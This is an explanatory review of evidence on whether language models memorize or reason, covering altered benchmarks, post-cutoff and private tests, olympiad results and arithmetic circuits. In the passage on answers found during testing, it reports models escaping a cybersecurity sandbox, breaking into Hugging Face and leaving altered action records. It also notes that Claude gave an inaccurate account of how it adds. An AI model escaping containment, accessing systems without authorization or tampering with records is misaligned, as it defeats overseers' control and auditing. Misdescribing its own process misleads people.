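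Before number size was controlled for, only eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The altered questions contained larger numbers on average, although the original study had said the range did not increase significantly. Once number size was controlled for, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

The remaining failures had different likely causes. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, no longer showed a significant drop when it could write a program and have a computer do the arithmetic, so it probably had trouble with large numbers. Only two models left Długosz and colleagues with no explanation except reliance on patterns from training. The 12 non-significant results are poor support for a general claim that language models can't reason, though they don't prove that those models had no drop, since a test with 100 templates can miss a small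 one. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the retest included no recent ones.

The retest also left out the irrelevant clauses, which produced the largest drops in the original study, up to 65%. Even o1-preview's accuracy fell by about 17.5%. These drops are too large to dismiss as sampling error, and they suggest that the models often tried to use a number just because it appeared in the problem. This is a flaw, but it is weak evidence that the models had memorized the original answers, because those answers were still correct.

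### Edits that break the old method

If an edit leaves the method unchanged, a model can succeed by reusing a stored solution with new numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, addresses this by altering 279 of the hardest problems from the MATH test in two ways. A simple edit leaves the original method usable, while a hard edit changes just as little of the wording but requires a different method. In the baker's problem, changing the price would be a simple edit, while giving the day's takings and asking for the morning's sales would be a hard one.

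OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the problems with hard edits than on the originals. Some of that drop probably came from difficulty, since the method the edited problems require may be harder for anyone. The errors are more informative because models sometimes applied the original method even though it no longer worked, as one would expect if they were retrieving solutions based on familiar wording.

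SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, given a description of the problem and the project's code. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues withheld the code and asked models which file contained the bug. The best model named the right file 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for projects that are not in SWE-bench.

The model didn't have the code, so it must have relied on hints in the description and on what it knew about the project. Some of that knowledge is legitimate, since a programmer who had worked on the project for years could also guess the file. The 23-point difference might come from memory of the test's bugs or from the test's use of well-known projects. Either way, naming the file is only the first step in fixing a bug, so the result doesn't show that the model had memorized the fix.

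### Apple's puzzles and the limits of output

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later Apple paper that shares several authors with GSM-Symbolic, tested reasoning models on larger puzzles instead of reworded ones. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is the same for any stack, but the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 127 moves for 7 disks and 1,023 for 10. The paper reported that the models' accuracy collapsed beyond a certain puzzle size, even when the prompt contained the algorithm.

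A model that has the method could still collapse like this. If it makes each move correctly 99% of the time, it will solve 28% of 7-disk puzzles and practically none with 10 disks. In a reply, Alex Lawsen added that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could produce. At ten tokens a move, 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens. He also noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution.

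Output limits can't explain all the failures, however. One model could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The Apple researchers suggested that the model had rarely seen river-crossing puzzles of that size in training. That is plausible, but river crossing is also harder because it has no equally simple rule for choosing the next move.

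Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published similar results, told Quanta Magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. Newer models can produce longer solutions. In the planning study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Corrêa and colleagues did not rerun Apple's puzzles, though, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who considers Apple's results obsolete, said only that it would be interesting to revisit them.

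### How people do on unfamiliar versions

People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks. Most adults would add two numbers more slowly in base 9 and make more mistakes, but nobody would conclude that they had memorized ordinary addition. Irrelevant numbers mislead people too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told young pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, and most of the pupils calculated an age from those numbers.

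Wu and colleagues expect that people given enough time could overcome most of their difficulty with altered problems, but they didn't test anyone. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell compared people with GPT models on letter puzzles that used a rearranged alphabet. People's accuracy stayed high, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Other researchers replied that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code to count positions in the new alphabet, which suggests that part of its problem was counting.

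Time matters when comparing models with people. A model that answers immediately is more like a person who must answer on the spot than one with pencil and paper. Reasoning models use extra tokens much as people use extra time. o1-preview used more tokens on rare ciphers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used more on disguised plans. A model that reaches nearly the same accuracy on an altered problem by doing more work behaves like a person who knows a method but is used to applying it under other conditions.

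### What the drop and the remaining score measure

If a model does worse on altered versions that are no harder, and the drop is larger than sampling error, then its success on the originals depended partly on familiarity. The drop doesn't show whether the model had stored the answer, learned a template, or had more practice applying a general method to common material. GPT-4's results with shifts of 2 and 3 are good evidence that it relied on familiarity, but a model that had learned a separate procedure for each common shift would produce the same pattern as one that had memorized many encoded words.

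A model's score on the altered problems is evidence of an ability that doesn't depend on whatever the researcher changed. If the altered problems are harder, the score understates that ability. GPT-4 got 38.6% of base-9 sums right, far more than someone who could only recite ordinary sums would, and Wu and colleagues accept that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

The score on the altered version can also overstate a model's ability, because that version may be familiar too. Wu and colleagues can't be sure how rare their unusual conditions were in the training data. Mystery Blocksworld and GSM-Symbolic have been public for years, and a developer could easily generate disguised planning problems or new versions of word problems for reinforcement learning. High scores on these tests are therefore weaker evidence than they would have been when the tests first appeared, which is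 a reason to use newly written problems as well.

Results since 2023 nevertheless count against the view that the strongest models succeed on these tasks by recalling stored answers alone. If they did, disguising a planning problem should still severely hurt their performance, as it did for GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its successes. A critic could attribute its remaining successes to practice on disguised problems, but would then be claiming that the model learned a method general enough to work on new tasks with meaningless names.

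## Performance on problems that did not exist at training time

Even a heavily rewritten problem has an original that may be in the training data. Researchers avoid some of this exposure by testing models on problems published after the training cutoff, problems kept private, and unsolved problems.

### What new problems rule out

The table shows which kinds of exposure each test excludes, using the categories from the baker's problem.

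| Problems | The text with its answer | A reworded copy | The template | The method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published after the cutoff | excluded if the stated cutoff is accurate | excluded only if nobody published an equivalent problem earlier | possible | possible |
| Kept private | excluded unless the test leaked | excluded only if nobody published an equivalent problem | possible | possible |
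| Open | excluded if the problem really is open | excluded if the problem really is open | possible | possible |

The answer to a new question can already be in print, as with the private genetics test written from published case reports. Angulo and colleagues also describe tests in which a model has to predict something from historical evidence, such as which gene causes a disease. If the gene was discovered before the training cutoff, the model may just remember the answer.

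Open problems rule out memorization better than other problems do, because no corpus can contain a solution that no one has found. But we learn little from a model's failure on one, since every mathematician who tried it has failed too.

### GPT-4 before and after September 2021

Most of GPT-4's training data came from before September 2021. In March 2023, soon after its release, Horace He reported on Twitter that it had solved ten out of ten of the easiest older problems on the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

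A more systematic study, *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023), also reports a sharp drop in GPT-4's performance on Codeforces problems published after its training cutoff.

Suppose a model solves 80% of old problems but only 10% of equally hard new ones. If 10% is its real ability, it could have solved only 10 of every 100 old problems by skill. It must have solved 70 of the other 90, or about 78%, from memory.

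The drop could have a cause other than memory, such as harder problems after 2021. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence that online copies had helped. They counted how often each Codeforces problem was mentioned on GitHub, where programmers share code, and compared 6,738 problems from before the cutoff with 1,378 from after it. If GPT-4 had learned from online copies, it should have done better on frequently mentioned problems, but only among those from before the cutoff.

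For older problems, each one-unit increase in the log of a problem's number of mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. For newer problems there was no association, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase in odds as large as 4.5%.

The association was much stronger on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually single numbers. The odds of a correct answer there rose by 47.8% for each unit. This fits memorization, because a number is easier to store than a program. GPT-4 solved none of the roughly 70 Project Euler puzzles published after the cutoff.

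Some of the evidence is harder to reconcile with simple memorization. GPT-4 was no better at giving the titles of frequently mentioned Codeforces problems than those of less frequently mentioned ones, though it could have stored a solution without the problem's title. It also did better on easy older problems than on hard ones, which recitation alone doesn't obviously explain. Solutions to easy problems may be shorter and so easier to store, or GPT-4 may have combined some real skill with what it remembered. The problems also changed after the cutoff, with the median length of public test inputs rising from 18 characters to 38. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could have affected both the problems and GPT-4's performance.

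A better test would give the same problems to two models with different training cutoffs. If each model's accuracy dropped at its own cutoff, a change in the problems couldn't explain both drops. Publication dates can also be unreliable, since some questions on LeetCode, a practice site for programming interviews, had circulated on discussion boards before the site published them.

Contamination is still the best explanation for much of the drop in GPT-4's scores on new problems. Its scores on old Codeforces problems would have been a very poor predictor of its performance in the next contest.

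### A newly written twin of GSM8K

Old and new problems are easier to compare if someone writes the new ones to match the old. Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a public test of grade-school mathematics. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting test, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models.

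The researchers matched GSM1k to GSM8K by the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answer. When they showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, the people picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. GSM1k was therefore probably no harder than GSM8K.

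Models scored up to about 8 points lower on GSM1k. With more than 1,200 problems in each set, the difference between two scores near 70% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models scored consistently lower across versions and sizes. The best models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored almost as well on GSM1k.

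Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorized the test. The relationship was moderate, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Training on imitations of GSM8K, for example, may explain some of the remaining variation.

Even the models that scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k could solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k. Memorization or targeted practice had raised its GSM8k score above its real ability.

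Zhang and colleagues think that a sufficiently capable model learns to solve problems like those in GSM8K even if it has also seen the test. They doubt that the best models did about as well on the new problems because their developers removed GSM8K from the training data more carefully. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and they consider it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

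GSM1k can't distinguish a model that has learned GSM8K's templates from one with broader arithmetic ability. Its writers each saw three GSM8K problems as examples, and the researchers put five solved GSM8K problems in every prompt. A model that could calculate the total price of any number of loaves, but couldn't work backward from the total to the number of loaves, could still do well on many such problems. The best models scored only slightly lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which is good evidence that they weren't relying on stored answers but doesn't show how far their ability extends.

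### Olympiad mathematics

Mathematical olympiads provide harder problems, and new ones every year. Contestants also have to write proofs, so a correct guess earns little credit.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, and experienced olympiad competitors graded the proofs. Seven models scored 2 points or less out of 42. The best, a version of DeepSeek-R1 released more than two months after the contest, averaged 12.6.

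The same kind of model already did about as well as top human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. One possible reason is that models had memorized similar problems. Another is that reinforcement learning had rewarded correct final answers and done little to teach proof. Petrov and colleagues found signs of the second. Models often generalized a pattern from a few small cases, which can produce the right number but doesn't prove anything. They also boxed final answers when the problem asked for a proof.

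Later models did much better on later contests.

| Contest | Best reported score |
|---|---|
| USA Mathematical Olympiad, March 2025 | 12.6 out of 42 (30%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 35 out of 42 (83%) |
| Putnam competition for undergraduates, December 2025 | 86% |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad, March 2026 | 98.2% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2026 | 42 out of 42 (100%) |

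The Putnam and 2026 USA results come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, a platform that regularly tests models on new mathematics. The paper puts the best score in the 2025 USA contest by a model released beforehand at just under 5%. But Petrov and colleagues count Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, as available before the problems became public. The improvement is large from either starting score.

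GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% in the 2026 USA contest, but OpenAI released it in April, after the contest. The earlier GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5 alone.

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, South China Morning Post, 2026). In 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote announced perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores (*AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, The Straits Times, 2026).

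The companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and had limited time to submit solutions. RedNote says it allowed no human help and the Olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. An investor, Deedy Das, also reported perfect scores for four other models that he tested himself. But Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says AI agents based on Claude graded those solutions, so his results are weaker evidence.

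Stored copies of the solutions can't explain these scores if the companies followed the rules. A critic could still say that the problems resembled older ones. Suppose a model could solve a problem only if its training data contained a similar enough one, and each problem independently had a 50% chance of meeting that condition. The model would get all six right about once in 64 contests. With a 20% chance, it would do so about once in 15,600. The critic therefore has to claim either that nearly every olympiad problem closely resembles one in the training data, or that models can adapt solutions from less similar problems, which is much of the ability in dispute.

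Human contestants also study past problems, and a perfect score could come from combining techniques that both people and models have practised. The results don't show how well models do when no standard technique works.

### Private tests

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which keeps nearly all of them private. Its hardest section, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the section saturated.

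The two scores come from different versions of the test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These errors may have lowered earlier scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if they had made 42% of Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a perfect model could still have scored 58%.

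A more serious concern is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions, as Epoch acknowledged in January 2025. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch held some problems back to check. Outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI kept to the agreement. But Astra scored 97.6% on 43 problems, so it failed only about one and must have solved nearly all of any that OpenAI hadn't seen.

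The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests how well models adapt to unfamiliar situations. It puts a model in small, game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. A revised version of the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports 62.7% for Astra in September.

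That last figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, which works the same way for every company's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing long histories. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The gap suggests that many of Astra's failures came from trouble keeping track of earlier moves, though the second harness may also have handled part of what the test was meant to measure.

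Developers could have trained their models on similar games after seeing ARC-AGI-3's public examples. If they did, part of the rise from 0.50% reflects practice on the format. Stored moves would help little in an unseen environment, but familiarity with common kinds of rules and goals could help a lot.

Testing a commercial model also makes a test less private, because the testers have to send the problems to the developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They thought developers were unlikely to train on the problems, but held back a small number so they could later check for a leak.

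### Answers found during the test

A new problem gives little protection if the model can look up the answer while it works, because it can then get the right answer without solving the problem. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination and distinguish it from everything that happens in training.

The files that come with a test sometimes contain the answer. For example, a programming test may ask a model to fix a bug in a project whose saved history includes the later fix. Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that models score lower when testers block access to that history. A model with web access can also search for the test and its answers. Contamination therefore depends on the test run, because the same model may have web access in one run and not in another.

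MathArena's ArXivMath test has 103 questions based on the abstracts of mathematics papers from January to April 2026. Each has a definite answer, such as a number or a formula, that appears in the paper, so the researchers turned off web search. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of the questions correctly. This is good evidence that it could do more than find papers, although some answers may be easier to guess than to prove.

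MathArena also took claims from recent papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove the false versions. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, while the next-best model did so 38% of the time. A model's claim to have proved something new is therefore weak evidence until somebody checks the proof.

Blocking the web may not stop very capable models from looking up answers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Angulo and colleagues report that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. Testers can normally read the record of a model's actions to see whether it looked up an answer, but in this case the records had been altered.

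### Open problems and who solved them

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Thomas Bloom maintains a website that tracks their status. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that his site listed a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, who had also publicised GPT-5's work on the problems, confirmed that the solutions came from the literature.

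Finding an obscure paper that answers a question in different terms is useful and takes more than matching words. But it is a kind of retrieval, and it would have passed for original mathematics if Bloom hadn't known what his own list meant. Someone has to search the literature for an earlier solution before a solution to an "open" problem can count as evidence against memorization.

Epoch AI now has a more systematic test, a set of 68 open Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them with a fixed budget for each problem. Difficulty could explain at least part of the contrast with 97.6% on FrontierMath, so the gap doesn't show that models do well only where a solution already exists. FrontierMath's problems are ones their writers could solve, while the Erdős problems are still open after mathematicians tried the obvious approaches, often for decades. We would expect even a very good mathematician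 to solve few of them. If nobody finds earlier solutions to the two that the model solved, those successes are stronger evidence against recall than the 66 failures are for it.

OpenAI has since made much larger claims. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), it released 722 manuscripts by an AI model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. This check gives strong assurance that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the result described in the manuscript and that the result is new. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs may contain errors. The collection as a whole has not yet been verified, and OpenAI hasn't given outsiders access to the model to repeat the work.

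Outside mathematics, it can be harder to tell who contributed what. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*The New York Times*, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

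If the group is right, the discovery isn't a clear example of a model finding something nobody knew. Claude may still have added something, such as a connection the researchers had missed. To find out, someone would need to compare the group's earlier notes with a full record of what Claude received and produced. The training cutoff wouldn't settle the question, because unpublished findings can reach a model through a conversation.

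## What circuits for arithmetic show about computing and looking up

A correct answer to a new problem shows that a model didn't recall the whole answer, but not what it did instead. To find out, researchers examine the activity inside models as they work. They have studied arithmetic especially closely because we know what a correct method looks like, new problems are easy to generate and check, and there are far too many sums for any model to store them all.

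However, most of these studies use small numbers. Any large language model can store the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so only evidence from inside the model can show whether it computes these sums or looks them up.

### How researchers find a circuit

Most language models are transformers, networks that keep a long list of numbers for each token and update it at every layer. The attention heads in a layer copy information from one token's list to another's, and the layer's neurons transform the information within each list. A circuit is a set of heads and neurons that together cause a particular behaviour.

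The usual way to find a circuit is to change part of the model's activity and see how the output changes. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave Meta's Llama 3 8B the problem "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one part of the model with activity recorded while the model worked on "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, that part had helped to produce the answer.

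They tested the circuit by replacing the activity of each part of the model outside it with that part's average over many arithmetic problems. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every part averaged scores 0, so it accounted for nearly all of the model's performance on problems the model could solve.

### Addition as rotation

The clearest circuit comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies a one-layer network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and, after grokking, solved nearly all the others.

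The network adds by turning numbers into angles, much as we can add 4 hours and 5 hours by turning the hand of a clock twice. It stores a sine and a cosine for each number, then combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The result is the angle for *a* + *b*. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

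cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/113

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. The network uses five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value would hardly be enough, because with *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 would score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. With all five counted equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

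Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The formula also explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

Even this network looks something up, because it has to store the sines and cosines. But it stores only five pairs of values for each of 113 numbers, or 1,130 values in total, far fewer than the 12,769 answers. It looks up the values for *a* and *b* and calculates the answer from them.

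Other networks solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a different circuit, but proposes that one abstract algorithm underlies all these circuits. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers.

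*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a small transformer turns modular multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. If the numbers wrap around at 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 = 3⁵, which is 5. The network's activity had looked disorderly because earlier researchers analysed it with a mathematical tool suited to addition. Failing to find an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't have one.

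### Number codes in language models

Networks trained only on sums might learn methods that models trained on ordinary text would not. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore studied GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They finetuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, and it solved 99.74% of the sums they had held out of training.

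The researchers read off the answer the model would have given at each of its 48 layers. In the middle layers, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. Some parts of the model raised the scores of all numbers of about the right size, while others raised the scores of numbers with the right remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. For 15 + 93, for example, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers. Together, the parts gave 108 the highest score.

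Much of this ability depended on number codes from pretraining. When the same network was trained on sums from scratch, it showed no sign of the remainder codes and was less accurate. With the initial token codes from a pretrained model, it reached perfect accuracy on the held-back sums. Pretraining had apparently supplied a useful way to represent numbers rather than the answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar codes in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, without finetuning them. The code for a number *a* combines these values:

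*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This is a kind of helix. The height gives the number's size, and the angles repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The angle for *T* = 10, for example, gives the last digit.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes for *a* and *b* to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the code for *a* + *b*, and later layers turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the model's activity with values from their formula, most of that activity's effect on the answer remained, so the model uses these codes.

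The researchers could not isolate the step that combines two codes into one. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, as Nanda's network does. But this step matters most in a dispute about lookup, since a model could instead use the two codes to find an entry in a stored table.

### A bag of narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied two of the same models, along with two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, rather than a single algorithm. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B becomes active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Other neurons become active when a number is even or lies in a certain range.

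Several rules can together identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, a second favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results from 155 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three.

About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers accounted for most of the model's performance on each operation, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a rule they could describe. These 3,200 neurons are too few to have a separate one for each of the roughly 500,000 subtractions with whole numbers up to 1,000 and no negative results. Switching off the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems.

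The researchers had expected fewer rules to apply to problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but slightly more did. Those rules gave less total support to the correct answer. People also make mistakes in column addition, but that method guarantees the right answer if they do each step correctly, which a collection of rules like this does not.

The bag of heuristics and the periodic codes may partly describe the same activity. A rule that favours answers ending in 8 repeats every ten numbers, and a rule that favours answers from 150 to 180 roughly estimates the answer's size. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic codes but think these are only part of the mechanism. They also defined the types of rule by hand, so another way of sorting the neurons might reveal more structure.

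### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, on its Transformer Circuits Thread research site. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the effect of Claude's neurons using "features" that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features led to an answer.

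To add 36 and 59, Claude uses two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The other uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to "ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Suppressing the feature for the final 6 changed Claude's answer to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit and kept its estimate of the sum's size. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, though adding 6 and 6 for the last digit would have given 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Still, the experiments show that the last digit and the approximate size depend on largely separate parts of the model.

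The researchers call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table feature. They also explain why a network needs something like it. Suppose a single neuron had to detect sums of 5 by adding a signal *p* from the first number to a signal *q* from the second, and firing if the total was positive. It should fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[*p*(1) + *q*(4)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(3)] = [*p*(1) + *q*(3)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(4)]

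If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the neuron would also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, and features for particular pairs of digits provide one.

### How much a small table can do

There are 100 ordered pairs of digits, so a lookup table with 100 entries is enough to give the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The estimate of the sum's size only has to be within 4 of the right answer, because different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart.

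The estimate could also come from a table. Suppose a model rounded each number to the nearest multiple of 5. Each would be off by at most 2, so the rounded sum would always be within 4 of the right answer. For 36 + 59, the model would add 35 and 60 to get 95. There are 21 multiples of 5 from 0 to 100, and so 441 pairs of them. Together with the 100 pairs of digits, the model would need 541 entries, about a twentieth of the full list. Rounding to the nearest ten would be too rough, because 36 + 59 would become 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105.

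This invented model is simpler than Claude, but it shows the limits of the approach. The table compares it with a full list and with column addition, which uses the digit pairs and a rule for carrying.

| Method | Entries for numbers below 100 | Entries for numbers below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| List of complete sums | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Digit pairs and rounded sums | 541 | 40,501 |
| Column addition | 100 | 100 |

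The second method works for sums the model has never seen, but unlike column addition, it needs a larger table as the numbers get longer. A model could avoid this by reading the size from the height of the helix, but Kantamneni and Tegmark present early evidence that this signal is too noisy in GPT-J to give accurate sums by itself.

### Lookup or computation

Claude looks up pairs of digits but computes complete sums. Block's machine would need an entry for 36 + 59 itself, whereas Claude combines the entry for 6 and 9 with a separate estimate.

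Children do much the same with times tables. A child who has memorized that 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 3 = 12 can multiply 42 by 3 and get 126. We say the child calculated the answer, even though each single-digit multiplication came from memory. But the child's method also works for a ten-digit number, and nobody has shown that Claude's does.

Claude also uses the same entry in very different settings. A companion study in the Transformer Circuits Thread found the feature for 6 and 9 active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. That year is 1995, the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the model was adding, at least for the last digit, rather than recalling a memorized citation. The same feature helped it predict the end time of an astronomical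 observation that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes.

Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the answer 9 more likely, but other features detect the remaining multiplication and help the model use 9 to reach 27. In a smaller experiment, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, copied a circuit for six-digit addition into a new model and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The new model learned to use the circuit for both operations.

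When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its features showed that it had used the two parallel paths instead. Claude had probably learned the explanation from text about arithmetic.

Philosophers have used circuits to argue about understanding. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses Nanda's network as a case study of going from memorizing to using an algorithm. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that circuits make it increasingly hard to claim that models only imitate patterns in language. They add that circuits support this conclusion only together with a theory of what understanding is. Their own theory has several levels and gives weight to how a model unifies separate cases, as Nanda's network does when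 it handles thousands of sums with one method.

A sceptic could accept all the findings about Claude and still deny that a set of parallel shortcuts amounts to understanding addition. Beckmann and Queloz agree that such combinations are unlike human thought, but they don't think understanding has to take the human form. This disagreement is about whether to call the mechanism understanding, and neither side needs to claim that Claude stores the answer to 36 + 59.

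### Evidence that arithmetic depends on memory

Some evidence links arithmetic more closely to recall. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire looked for the weights that models use to recite training text.

They split each large block of weights in the open model OLMo 2 7B into many simple components, then estimated each component's curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when that component changes. A component used to recite one passage matters a lot for that passage and hardly at all for others. If its curvature is 100 for one text and 0 for 999 others, its average is 0.1, while a widely used component with a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 texts has an average of 1. Removing the components with the lowest average should therefore remove recitation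 first.

The edited model recited much less of its training text and got worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic. It did not get worse at logical reasoning or at answering factual questions when the prompt contained the information.

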